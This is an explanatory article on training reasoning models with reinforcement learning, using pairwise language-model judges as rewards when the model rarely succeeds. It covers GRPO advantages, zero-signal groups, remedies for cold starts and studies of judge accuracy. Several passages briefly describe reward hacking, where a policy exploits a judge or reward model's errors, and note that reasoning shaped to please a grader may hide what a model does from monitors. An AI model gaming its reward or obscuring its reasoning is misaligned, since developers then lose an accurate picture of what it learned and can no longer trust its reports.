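# Pairwise language-model judges as rewards for training reasoning models, and the problem of starting from near-zero success

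## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, and what a judge is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers often build this skill by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores each try, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring text more likely. In mathematics and programming, the program usually scores only the result, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

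This kind of training needs some successes. If the model fails a problem every time, all its attempts get the same reward of 0, and the training procedure can't favor one over another, even if one went wrong only in its last line and another made no progress at all. A second language model, called a judge, can read the attempts and compare them, and researchers have begun to use judges' verdicts as rewards. How a training step uses those verdicts determines whether a weak model gets better at reasoning or only at producing answers the judge prefers.

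### One training step on one problem

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks the next action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that we will use as an example. A quiz has ten questions. A right answer earns 5 points on a difficult question and 3 on an easy one, and a wrong answer loses 1 point on either. The first question is difficult, and each later question is difficult if the previous answer was right and easy if it was wrong. How many different final scores are possible? The correct answer is 27.

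The policy first writes N complete responses to a problem. Each response is called an attempt, or rollout, and the N attempts form a group. The attempts differ because the policy samples its tokens with some randomness. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Zhou and colleagues used 8 attempts per question.

An answer checker, or verifier, then scores the attempts. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could find it. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek also added an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Ignoring that second reward, if N is 4 and the attempts at the quiz problem end in 27, 41, 20 and 27, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

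What drives the update is each attempt's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known way of computing it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *ThinkPrior* (2026) still describes as widely used. For attempt i with reward R_i,

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In the example, the group mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation, which Zhou and colleagues define with division by N, is also 0.5. The advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for each right attempt and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for each wrong one, so the four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1.

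Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results. If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions whose attempts vary little in correctness produce larger advantages. But if all the attempts are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Zhou and colleagues call these zero-variance groups "non-diverse reward groups", and *ThinkPrior* calls them "silent groups".

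The last part of the step changes the policy's parameters. For each token, the training procedure divides the probability the policy now assigns to it by the probability the policy assigned when it wrote the attempt. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the parameters to increase the product. A positive advantage therefore makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move a probability very far in one update, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 such steps, during which the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

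GRPO was attractive mainly because it takes less compute and memory than the earlier standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the remaining reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group mean instead. Zhou and colleagues train with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that computes the advantage in the same way but clips differently.

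### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the single advantage

Every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of the attempts that end in 27 makes two counting mistakes that cancel, the mistaken lines still get +1. Likewise, a sound opening in the attempt that ends in 20 gets −1. Because the reward does not show which steps were good, training can separate useful steps from incidental ones only over many attempts.

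ByteDance's Seed team, in *VAPO* (2025), see this as a reason to return to value models, which can in principle trace each token's effect on the final reward. They argue that value models are most needed in long reasoning, where a subtle error in one step often ruins the whole attempt, but concede that a good one is hard to train on such long texts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same difficulty in crediting individual steps when a model learns to fix software bugs. The model received one reward after about ten turns of shell commands, with nothing to indicate which turns had mattered.

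An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the intermediate reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* explored both with GRPO. In its process version, a trained model scores the end of each reasoning step, and the training procedure normalises these scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps. If an attempt has three steps with normalised scores of +1, +1 and −2, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −1, and those in the third −2. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the first step, even though that step's own score was positive.

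A judge that reads the reasoning and returns one score per attempt supplies a process reward, because the score depends on the steps. GRPO nevertheless gives every token in the attempt the same credit. Such a reward can rank a failed attempt with nearly sound reasoning above a hopeless one, but it cannot identify the line where the reasoning went wrong.

DeepSeek used no neural reward model on its reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that a policy raises its reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure. Anyone who uses a judge as a reward has to answer the same objection, since a judge is also a neural network whose mistakes a policy can learn to exploit.

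### Pointwise and pairwise judges

A pointwise judge scores one attempt on its own. A pairwise judge compares two attempts at the same problem and outputs which is better, or that they tie. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both, along with a listwise judge, which is given more than two attempts at once. Any of these judges may or may not be given the reference answer, which is the known correct answer to the problem. In that paper, the judge writes out its reasoning before its score, and only the score is used to train the policy.

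Zhou and colleagues use a short pairwise prompt that contains the problem, the reference answer and two responses labelled A and B, followed by the instruction "Which response is better? Compare the final answers and reasoning quality." The judge must keep its analysis under 500 words and end with A, B or Tie.

One published verdict compares two responses to the quiz problem, from a group in which every attempt was wrong. Response A counted 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, said the number of distinct scores should be moderate, and gave 41. Response B found 2 possible scores after one question and 4 after two, concluded that there are 2n scores after n questions, and gave 20. The judge chose B because A was an unsupported guess, while B showed some reasoning and came closer to 27.

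The judge's argument about B's reasoning is fairly sound. The pattern holds for one, two and three questions but fails at four, where nine scores are possible, so B used a sensible method but stopped checking too early. The argument that B's answer is close to 27 is weaker, because a wrong count can be close to the right one by accident. The judge could use this argument only because the prompt contained the reference answer.

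Zhou and colleagues also wrote a pointwise prompt, which asks for 1 if the response is completely correct, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is incorrect or has fatal errors. Both quiz attempts would presumably get 0, so the scores would not show which was better. A finer scale could avoid this, but the judge would have to apply it consistently to attempts that it sees separately, and Zhou and colleagues regard that as the main weakness of pointwise scoring. A pairwise judge only has to decide which of two attempts is better, but its verdicts must still be combined into a numerical reward for each attempt in the group.

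*Teach-to-Reason* (2026) has a small model compare two reasoning traces on exam questions about chest X-rays. The judge receives the X-ray report and the official answer, and checks for correct, consistent reasoning that supports that answer. It must name a winner, and the training procedure discards malformed verdicts. Both *Teach-to-Reason* and *Reasoning Arena* randomise the order of the two texts, because judges can favour a text for its position.

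### Private reasoning and the worked solution

Many reasoning models first write thinking text, the private reasoning, which is often long and untidy. They then write a response for the user, which may include a worked solution that explains the main steps in order. A chain of thought can appear in either place. The two versions can differ a good deal, and studies of judging "reasoning" do not all use the same text.

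Zhou and colleagues' judge reads the worked solution, not the private reasoning before it. They say that two complete traces can exceed 160,000 tokens, which is too slow for their training system, and their judge could read at most 32,768 tokens. Their results are therefore evidence about rewarding good explanations. Training still affects the private reasoning indirectly, because a GRPO-style update applies one advantage to all the tokens of an attempt and so can reinforce reasoning that the judge never saw.

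At the other extreme, *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) includes a pointwise prompt instructing the judge to grade only the reasoning trace, on five levels from "very poor" to "excellent". When DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests, it based the helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

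The choice also matters for monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. Private reasoning that no reward has shaped may reflect what the model is doing more accurately than reasoning a policy has learned to make appealing to a grader.

### From human comparisons to answer checkers

Comparisons were used as a training signal long before reasoning models existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions were used as the reward. In some domains people found it easier to compare clips than to give them absolute scores. On some tasks the agents did better than agents trained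 on the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be better shaped, meaning that it can reward progress before the true reward does.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make some of the comparisons. The model read two responses to a harmful request and picked the better one according to a principle from a written list of about ten. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of labels and used that model as the reward, a method they named reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

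*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model, on tasks such as mathematics and instructions that a program can check were followed. *DeepSeek-R1* then applied checkers on a large scale. For general requests, DeepSeek still used a reward model, trained on pairs of responses compared by another of its models. It limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking.

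Training reasoning models with a pairwise judge returns to AI comparison, this time on tasks that already have a checker. Zhou and colleagues also do without a separate reward model. Their judge compares the attempts in the current group, and its verdicts directly determine each attempt's reward.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

A cold start here mainly means the phase in which the policy almost never earns the outcome reward. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes it in models that answer questions about specialised images. A valid response is so improbable that all the attempts in a group are likely to fail, and when they do, the advantages vanish and learning stalls. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) isolates the problem with a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. The policy receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten,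 and has to write the path from the centre to a given tip. Existing methods failed on this task.

"Cold-start data" are worked examples used for supervised training before reinforcement learning begins, and the term does not imply a cold start in the sense of near-zero success. DeepSeek collected thousands of these examples for R1, mainly to make its reasoning readable and conversational. R1-Zero, a related model, was trained without them, but it already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems when reinforcement learning began. Supervised training can help a model that starts with near-zero success if the examples raise its success rate above zero.

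## Why answer-only rewards say nothing when every attempt fails

A group of attempts provides no training signal when its rewards have zero variance. How often this happens depends on the policy's chance of solving the problem and the number of attempts in the group.

### The probability of a group with no signal

Let p be the policy's success rate on a problem, meaning the probability that any one attempt is right. The N attempts are independent samples from the same policy, so they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N and all right with probability p^N. These outcomes exclude each other, and together they cover every zero-variance group, so

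P(no signal) = (1 − p)^N + p^N.

If p = 0.01 and N = 8, the first term is 0.99^8, or about 0.923, and the second is negligible. Roughly 12 in 13 groups therefore contribute nothing to the update. The table gives this probability for other success rates and for a much larger group.

| Success rate p | No signal, N = 8 | No signal, N = 64 | Average attempts until first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | never |
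| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% | 2 |

The formula is symmetric, so with eight attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.9 also gives no signal 43% of the time. In nearly all of those groups every attempt is right, and the policy has little left to learn. *ThinkPrior* calls 1 − P(no signal) a problem's "learnability" and uses it to choose which problems to train on.

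The first success in a group makes the largest difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of one GRPO update for a group of N attempts, k of them right. The size is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(N − k))/N, multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong attempts. With eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0 for no successes, 0.33 for one, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for four, so a single success gives two thirds of the maximum.

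Success rates on long tasks can easily start near zero. *E3-TIR* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, gives the example of a task with ten necessary steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of a fully correct attempt is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Suppose the policy improves to 60% per step. Its success rate rises sixfold, to about 0.006, but the outcome reward barely reflects this improvement, because with eight attempts per group, the share of groups without a signal only falls from 99% to 95%.

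A group without a reward signal can still change the policy a little, because GRPO still penalizes drift from the reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect using 190 competition problems from MATH, each of which a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. The training loss can therefore change even when the model is learning nothing from the problems.

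### Rare success and no success

More sampling can help when the success rate p is small. If p is 0.001, the first correct attempt takes 1,000 tries on average, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. If p is exactly zero, the probability that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is 1 for any N, so extra attempts only use more compute. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "zero" usually means a success rate too small to yield a correct answer in any practical number of samples. But p can also be exactly zero, because many sampling procedures exclude the least likely tokens.

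Eight failures do not show which case applies. A policy with a success rate of 0.3 fails eight times in a row about 6% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that a policy may fail all 8 training attempts at a problem even though 256 attempts would include a success. For example, at a success rate of 0.01, there is a 92% chance that 8 attempts all fail and also a 92% chance that 256 attempts include at least one success.

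Many problems in ordinary training sets seem to lie in this range. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) counted how many attempts a 3-billion-parameter model needed to get its first correct answer. It needed at least eight attempts on over 28% of the MATH training questions. One school-level question about sit-ups took ten, so a standard group of eight attempts would have contained only failures.

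Failures that persist over many more attempts are a worse sign. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one with no success in 64 attempts and finds that GRPO brings little or no improvement on such problems. Even this threshold mixes the two cases, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

A lack of signal does not explain all slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often individual problems contributed to an update with groups of eight. Problems on which the model improved slowly contributed in an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for easy ones. But each of the 156 problems in this analysis contributed at least once across the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average problem that the model did learn. GRPO did not give the slow problems weaker updates either,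 because when their rewards varied, dividing by the standard deviation scaled them up about 17% more than the easy ones. Something other than missing signals must have held the model back on those 35 problems.

Sometimes every attempt in a group fails because of a length limit rather than faulty reasoning. Verma (2026), in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a first run on an arithmetic puzzle in which a 256-token limit cut off every attempt before the answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the model learned to solve the puzzle almost perfectly. In another run, the task was beyond the model's ability, and the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps. Verma advises logging all-wrong and all-right groups separately, since an average reward does not show how many of each there are. These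 are one practitioner's experiences on a small budget, but it is worth checking the length limit before adding a more elaborate reward.

### Maze against FlowFree

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same binary reward at a high and a low starting success rate. They trained a model that generates videos of puzzles being solved, and a program checked whether each video obeyed the rules. In Maze, the video must show a path from start to goal. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured endpoints with paths that do not cross and together fill the grid. They used a version of GRPO with 16 attempts per group.

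Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 66.1% of the mazes and 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles. After 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it solved 72.9% of the mazes and 2.5% of the FlowFree puzzles. Its FlowFree success rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% at every measurement in between. Zhu and colleagues conclude that successes on FlowFree were too rare within a group to give useful advantages.

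The average success rate alone does not seem to explain this. If the model had a 2.4% chance of solving each FlowFree puzzle, the formula implies that all 16 attempts in a group would fail about 68% of the time, so almost a third of the groups would still carry a signal. More likely, the model could solve a few easy puzzles fairly often and most of the others almost never. Averages like these understate the problem, because extra successes on an easy puzzle add no signal to the groups on a hard one.

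In their main run, Zhu and colleagues replaced the binary reward with one that adds up scores for measurable parts of a solution, such as whether the endpoints are intact and how much of the grid the paths fill. FlowFree success reached 7.9%. On Maze, training with this kind of reward ended at 72.2% success, slightly below the binary reward. Partial credit helped where success was rare but made little difference where it was already common. These rewards relied on rules written for each puzzle, and such rules are much harder to write for a mathematical argument.

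### A graph search with no successes at all

FlowFree had a few successes to build on. In October 2025, Jatin Prakash and Anirudh Buvanesh examined a policy that had none, in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They used the star-graph search puzzle introduced above. In a small example from their prompt, node 97 is the centre and the branches run 97–124–199, 97–285–182 and 97–81–252. If the destination is 252, the right answer is 97, 81, 252. The model sees the connections in scrambled order and has to reconstruct the branches in its chain of thought.

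The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and it made five attempts per problem. On the hard version, with ten branches of length ten, it never succeeded. A policy that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would be right one time in ten, so the model must also have had trouble following long branches. Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods, excluding supervised training on worked examples because they wanted to know what reinforcement learning could do without it.

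- **Dr. GRPO** is a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Five rewards of 0 still give five advantages of 0.
- **VinePPO** tries to find out which steps helped. It stops an attempt before and after each step, lets the current policy finish it three times from both points, and compares the success rates. If the policy succeeds in none of three continuations before a step and one of three after it, the step gets an advantage of 1/3. When no continuation ever succeeds, every step gets 0 − 0 = 0.
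- **Progress rewards** use the same subtraction, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The training procedure adds the resulting step advantages, multiplied by five, to the attempt's ordinary advantage.
- **Best-of-N-aware training** aims for at least one success in N attempts, here eight, in the hope that the policy will try more varied solutions.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though the two that need continuations ran about five times as long as the others to allow for late progress. The implementations seem sound, since all four methods learned the task on an easier graph with three branches of length three, which the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start. On that graph, VinePPO needed fewer steps than Dr. GRPO.

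Best-of-N-aware training failed differently. On a graph of intermediate difficulty that Dr. GRPO could learn, the policy began to repeat the same characters until it filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to very large updates against failed attempts. When N is 8 and nearly every attempt fails, the method's formula gives each failed attempt a weight of about 7, and there are hardly any correct attempts to balance it. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, relaxed over time, kept the text stable, but the success rate remained zero.

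Prakash and Buvanesh first computed progress rewards with a prover that, like the policy, could not solve the hard graphs, so the rewards gave no signal. They then tried two provers that they had already trained on graph search and that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time. The policy still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

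Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the provers were poorly aligned with the policy. A step counts as valuable if the prover can finish the problem from there, even though the policy may be unable to. A very strong prover also recovers from bad steps, so its success rate barely changes between a good step and a bad one. The paper that introduced progress rewards had warned about this and recommended a prover of moderate strength that resembles the policy. Prakash and Buvanesh did not establish the cause with a separate experiment.

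They also did not test a language-model judge. VinePPO's failure would not carry over directly to a judge, because a judge can rank one failed attempt above another without either being finished. The provers' failure is more worrying, because a judge could also give many non-zero advantages that do not lead the policy towards a correct answer.

What did work was to change the training problems. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five and trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO. The policy learned the easier graphs and then began to solve the hard ones. The choice of easier problems mattered a great deal:

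| Problems mixed with the hard graphs | Result on the hard graphs | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Success | To solve both kinds |
| Two branches of length five | Failure | Often to explore two branches and then commit to an answer |
| Five branches of length two | Failure | To look up a connection, with no sign of backtracking |
| All three of these kinds | Success | To solve every kind in the mixture |

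In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all of the easy half and none of the hard half. Prakash and Buvanesh think suitable problems teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back to try another. The policy can then search over combinations of these skills, which are far fewer than the possible sequences of tokens. They recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to predict which will transfer. These findings come from one small model and one artificial task, and they leave open how far the findings hold for mathematics or programming.

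### Remedies that need no judge

Imitating worked solutions can lift the success rate above zero, but a person or a stronger model has to write correct solutions, and the imitation has to carry over to new problems. Zhu and colleagues began this way because their base video model solved none of the mazes or FlowFree puzzles. Five passes over the solution videos produced starting rates of 66.1% on mazes and 2.4% on FlowFree. Five more passes raised the FlowFree rate only to 2.5%, so more imitation alone would not have fixed it.

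Supervised examples sometimes only need to teach a model the form of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys training methods for models that search the web over many steps. Most begin with a small supervised set, which mainly teaches the model to call its tools correctly and put its output in the expected format. A model that cannot do this may fail every attempt even if its reasoning is good. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead adds supervision during reinforcement learning, using a loss on correct solutions that a teacher model wrote in advance for problems where the whole group of attempts fails. This is equivalent to giving every token of the teacher's solution an advantage of +1.

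DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a strong enough base model can do without such examples. DeepSeek left them out because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would restrict what the model could discover. The model started with 15.6% accuracy on the AIME, and at that rate all 16 attempts in a group would fail only about 7% of the time. Success rates on the training questions must have varied, and some groups surely failed completely, but the model had plenty of successes to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can build on occasional success, but it doesn't show that training can work when the model never succeeds at the start.

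Mixing in easier problems, as in the graph search, assumes that they exist, that the policy can solve some of them, and that they use the skills the hard ones need. If none are available, a developer can derive them from the hard ones. *Cog-DRIFT* turns open-ended questions into easier formats, such as multiple choice. Accuracy rises because the policy has fewer possible answers to search through. After further training on the successful attempts, the policy also improves on the original questions. The developer has to know the correct answer, though, and the policy can guess it more easily in these formats.

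*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a hard problem into a chain of sub-questions whose answers a program can check. The policy receives the sub-questions but not the answers, and a sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right, which prevents rewards for lucky guesses late in the chain. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this stage alone raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests to 65.86%, compared with 55.80% for GRPO with answer-only rewards. The model started at 40.47%, so it was not starting from near-zero success overall, but the gains were largest on the AIME questions, where correct answers were rarest. The method needs sub-questions that have reliable answers and do not give away the solution.

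Adding a hint to the prompt can also produce successes. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems on which a policy had failed every time and used verified solutions to identify which abilities were missing. When the prompt also contained a simpler problem that required one of these abilities, the policy solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. A policy may therefore be able to solve problems with a measured success rate of zero when given a suitable hint, but it still has to learn to solve them without one.

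**Discarding and resampling.** DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removes zero-variance groups and samples more until the rewards vary within every group in the batch. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this as a way to guarantee informative updates. It works only if the training set contains enough problems that the policy sometimes solves, and problems that the policy never solves drop out. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of eight contains a success about once in 125 tries, so finding one takes a lot of sampling. Zhou and colleagues send these discarded groups to their judge.

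Moradi Kalarde and colleagues keep the total number of attempts fixed and decide after each result which question should get the next one. If one question shows both a success and a failure early on, it might get 4 attempts and a harder one 12, instead of 8 each. They report consistent improvements over standard GRPO across several models and datasets. The gain depends on having easier questions to take attempts from, and on the model solving the harder ones often enough that a few more attempts are likely to include a success.

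**Entropy-based advantages.** The last group of methods takes its signal from the policy's own probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high where the policy is uncertain. RL-ZVP uses each token's entropy to compute non-zero advantages when all the rewards are equal. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) ranks failed attempts by a token-entropy pattern that tends to accompany a problem's first success, and gives better-ranked failures higher advantages. It reports that hard problems then reach their first success sooner.

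These methods need neither a teacher nor extra data, but they assume that uncertainty in the right places is a sign of promising reasoning, and a policy can be just as uncertain when it is making no progress. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested two small models on text, image and video tasks and found that RL-ZVP stayed close to the GRPO baseline, as did LENS, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the policy was in it. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may not show either at its best. Two methods that trained on a teacher's solutions did better than the baseline on image tasks but worse on text and video, even though a correct solution contains far more information about a problem than the policy's own uncertainty does.

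## How a judge compares two pieces of reasoning, and how often it is right

A judge can supply the missing reward signal only if it picks the better attempt more often than chance on pairs of attempts from a policy that rarely succeeds. Most published accuracy figures come from easier pairs, in which one attempt is right and the other wrong, but they still show where judges tend to fail.

### One judgment

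A comparison is easier when the judge sees the reference answer, as Zhou and colleagues' judge does. The judge can then recognise a correct attempt from its last line, so it needs to assess the reasoning mainly when both attempts are right or both are wrong. Without the reference answer, the judge has to work out which attempt is correct, which takes much of the skill that the policy lacks.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that work without a reference answer and write out their thinking before the verdict. During training, the judges learned to list criteria for a good response, work out their own reference answer, check the responses for correctness and compare them. The pairwise judges' thinking settled at about 500 tokens. On the quiz problem from the first section, such a judge might notice that response B's pattern fails at four questions and reject its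 answer, even without finding the correct one.

The form of the verdict varies. Zhou and colleagues let their judge call a tie, while *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows only A or B. One version of J1 scores both responses and takes the higher-scoring one as the winner. Whether ties are allowed matters when every attempt has failed. The judge may then call every pair a tie, which leaves the group without a signal, but without that option it has to pick a winner even when it finds no difference.

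### Is comparing easier than scoring?

Suppose two failed attempts deserve 3 and 4 points out of 10. If a pointwise judge scores the weaker attempt 1.5 points too high, the scores become 4.5 and 4, and the order is wrong. In a comparison, a bias that favors both attempts equally cancels out. Coarse scores also produce ties, as they probably would for the two quiz attempts.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested this in a pre-registered experiment, with the tests and decision rules fixed before the data came in. The experiment used runs of LunarLander, a simple game in which a program lands a spacecraft on a pad, rather than chains of thought. Yu turned the runs into 2,046 text descriptions with physical measurements, engine use and the outcome. Two of Google's Gemini models then scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked groups of them. The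 game's reward determined which run was better. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Scoring each run | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

On the same pairs, comparing beat scoring by about 8 points for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger one. Yu had predicted that a stronger judge would narrow the gap, but Flash gave most descriptions one of a few scores (731 got a 9 and 274 got a 0), and half of its pairs tied. Its scores correctly ordered about 61% of the pairs that didn't tie. Much of the advantage of comparing therefore came from avoiding ties, which a finer scale might also have reduced.

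An accuracy of 66% probably understates how well these judges did. Their rankings were essentially perfect when one craft had crashed and the other had not, but matched the game's only 62–66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly, a rule nobody had told the judges about.

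*J1* gives less support to pairwise comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same data and found the pointwise judges more accurate under a strict measure. Under that measure, a pairwise judge is right only if it picks the better response in both orders, and a pointwise judge is right only if it gives the better response a higher score, so ties count as wrong. The next table uses a more lenient measure, calculated from their results, which averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counts the pointwise judge's ties as half right. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench are collections of response pairs for questions with checkable answers.

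| Judge | Test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | PPE Correctness | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| J1, 8B | PPE Correctness | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| J1, 70B | PPE Correctness | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Neither format is clearly better on this measure. The kind of response pairs tested may explain the difference from Yu's result. When one response is right and the other wrong, a pointwise judge only has to decide whether each is correct. Correctness can't separate two wrong attempts, so comparison may help more there, but *J1* did not test that case.

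### Near ties between failures

Early in training, and on hard problems throughout, a judge mostly compares one failed attempt with another. Many of these pairs are near ties, such as two attempts that set up an equation wrongly in different ways. In Yu's accuracy test, scoring, comparing and ranking were all close to chance when the true difference was small.

Yu then used the weaker Gemini model as the judge to train a policy on a version of the game that also required the craft to land on the left half of the pad. The game's standard reward ignores this requirement, but the judge's instructions included it. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of pairs that compared a left landing with a right one. In the first training attempt, however, the craft crashed in every episode of all five runs.

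The 98% accuracy was measured on pairs unlike those from a policy that cannot land yet, which produces almost only crashes. The descriptions also lacked the speeds and leg contacts that would have distinguished a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added them, the judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53% on nearly equal ones.

With the better descriptions, the policy learned the new requirement in all five runs. About 99% of the episodes that did not end in a crash finished on the left. But only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Yu attributes the gap to the judge's errors on pairs of almost equally bad failures, which are most of what it compares early in training. Five runs of one small game are limited evidence, but few experiments come closer to testing a judge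 on a policy that always fails. Given these results, a developer could test the judge on pairs of failed attempts before training a reasoning model, and check that the text given to the judge includes whatever makes one failure better than another.

A judge's errors do less harm when they fall on near ties than when they are spread evenly over all pairs. Suppose a verdict counts as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If the judge is equally likely to be wrong on every pair, with error rate ε, the expected verdict is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. An error rate of 25% therefore halves the signal without reducing the noise. If the errors are concentrated among near ties, the clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. Yu tested this by corrupting about 25% of otherwise perfect labels on the ordinary landing task. The final score was 262 with clean labels, 258 with errors on near ties, and 70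 with errors spread evenly.

This makes near ties harmless only if the group also contains clear differences for the policy to learn from, and groups of crashes contained few. The judge was also wrong on 22% of the clearly different crashes, so its mistakes were not confined to near ties.

### Position bias and the swap test

A judge has position bias if the order of the two responses affects its choice. The usual check is the swap test, in which the judge sees the same pair in both orders. Its verdict is consistent if it picks the same response both times. A judge that always picks the first response is never consistent, while one that picks at random is consistent on half of the pairs and right in both orders on a quarter.

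Xu and colleagues ran the swap test on 11 judges and found them much less consistent on JudgeBench, whose pairs need a lot of reasoning, than on three collections whose pairs need little. They conclude that judges, including those trained by reinforcement learning, often guess on hard reasoning pairs instead of assessing them. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained first on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then with GRPO, was right in both orders on 54% of JudgeBench. On their own collection of questions from specialised academic fields, it was right in both orders on 28%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

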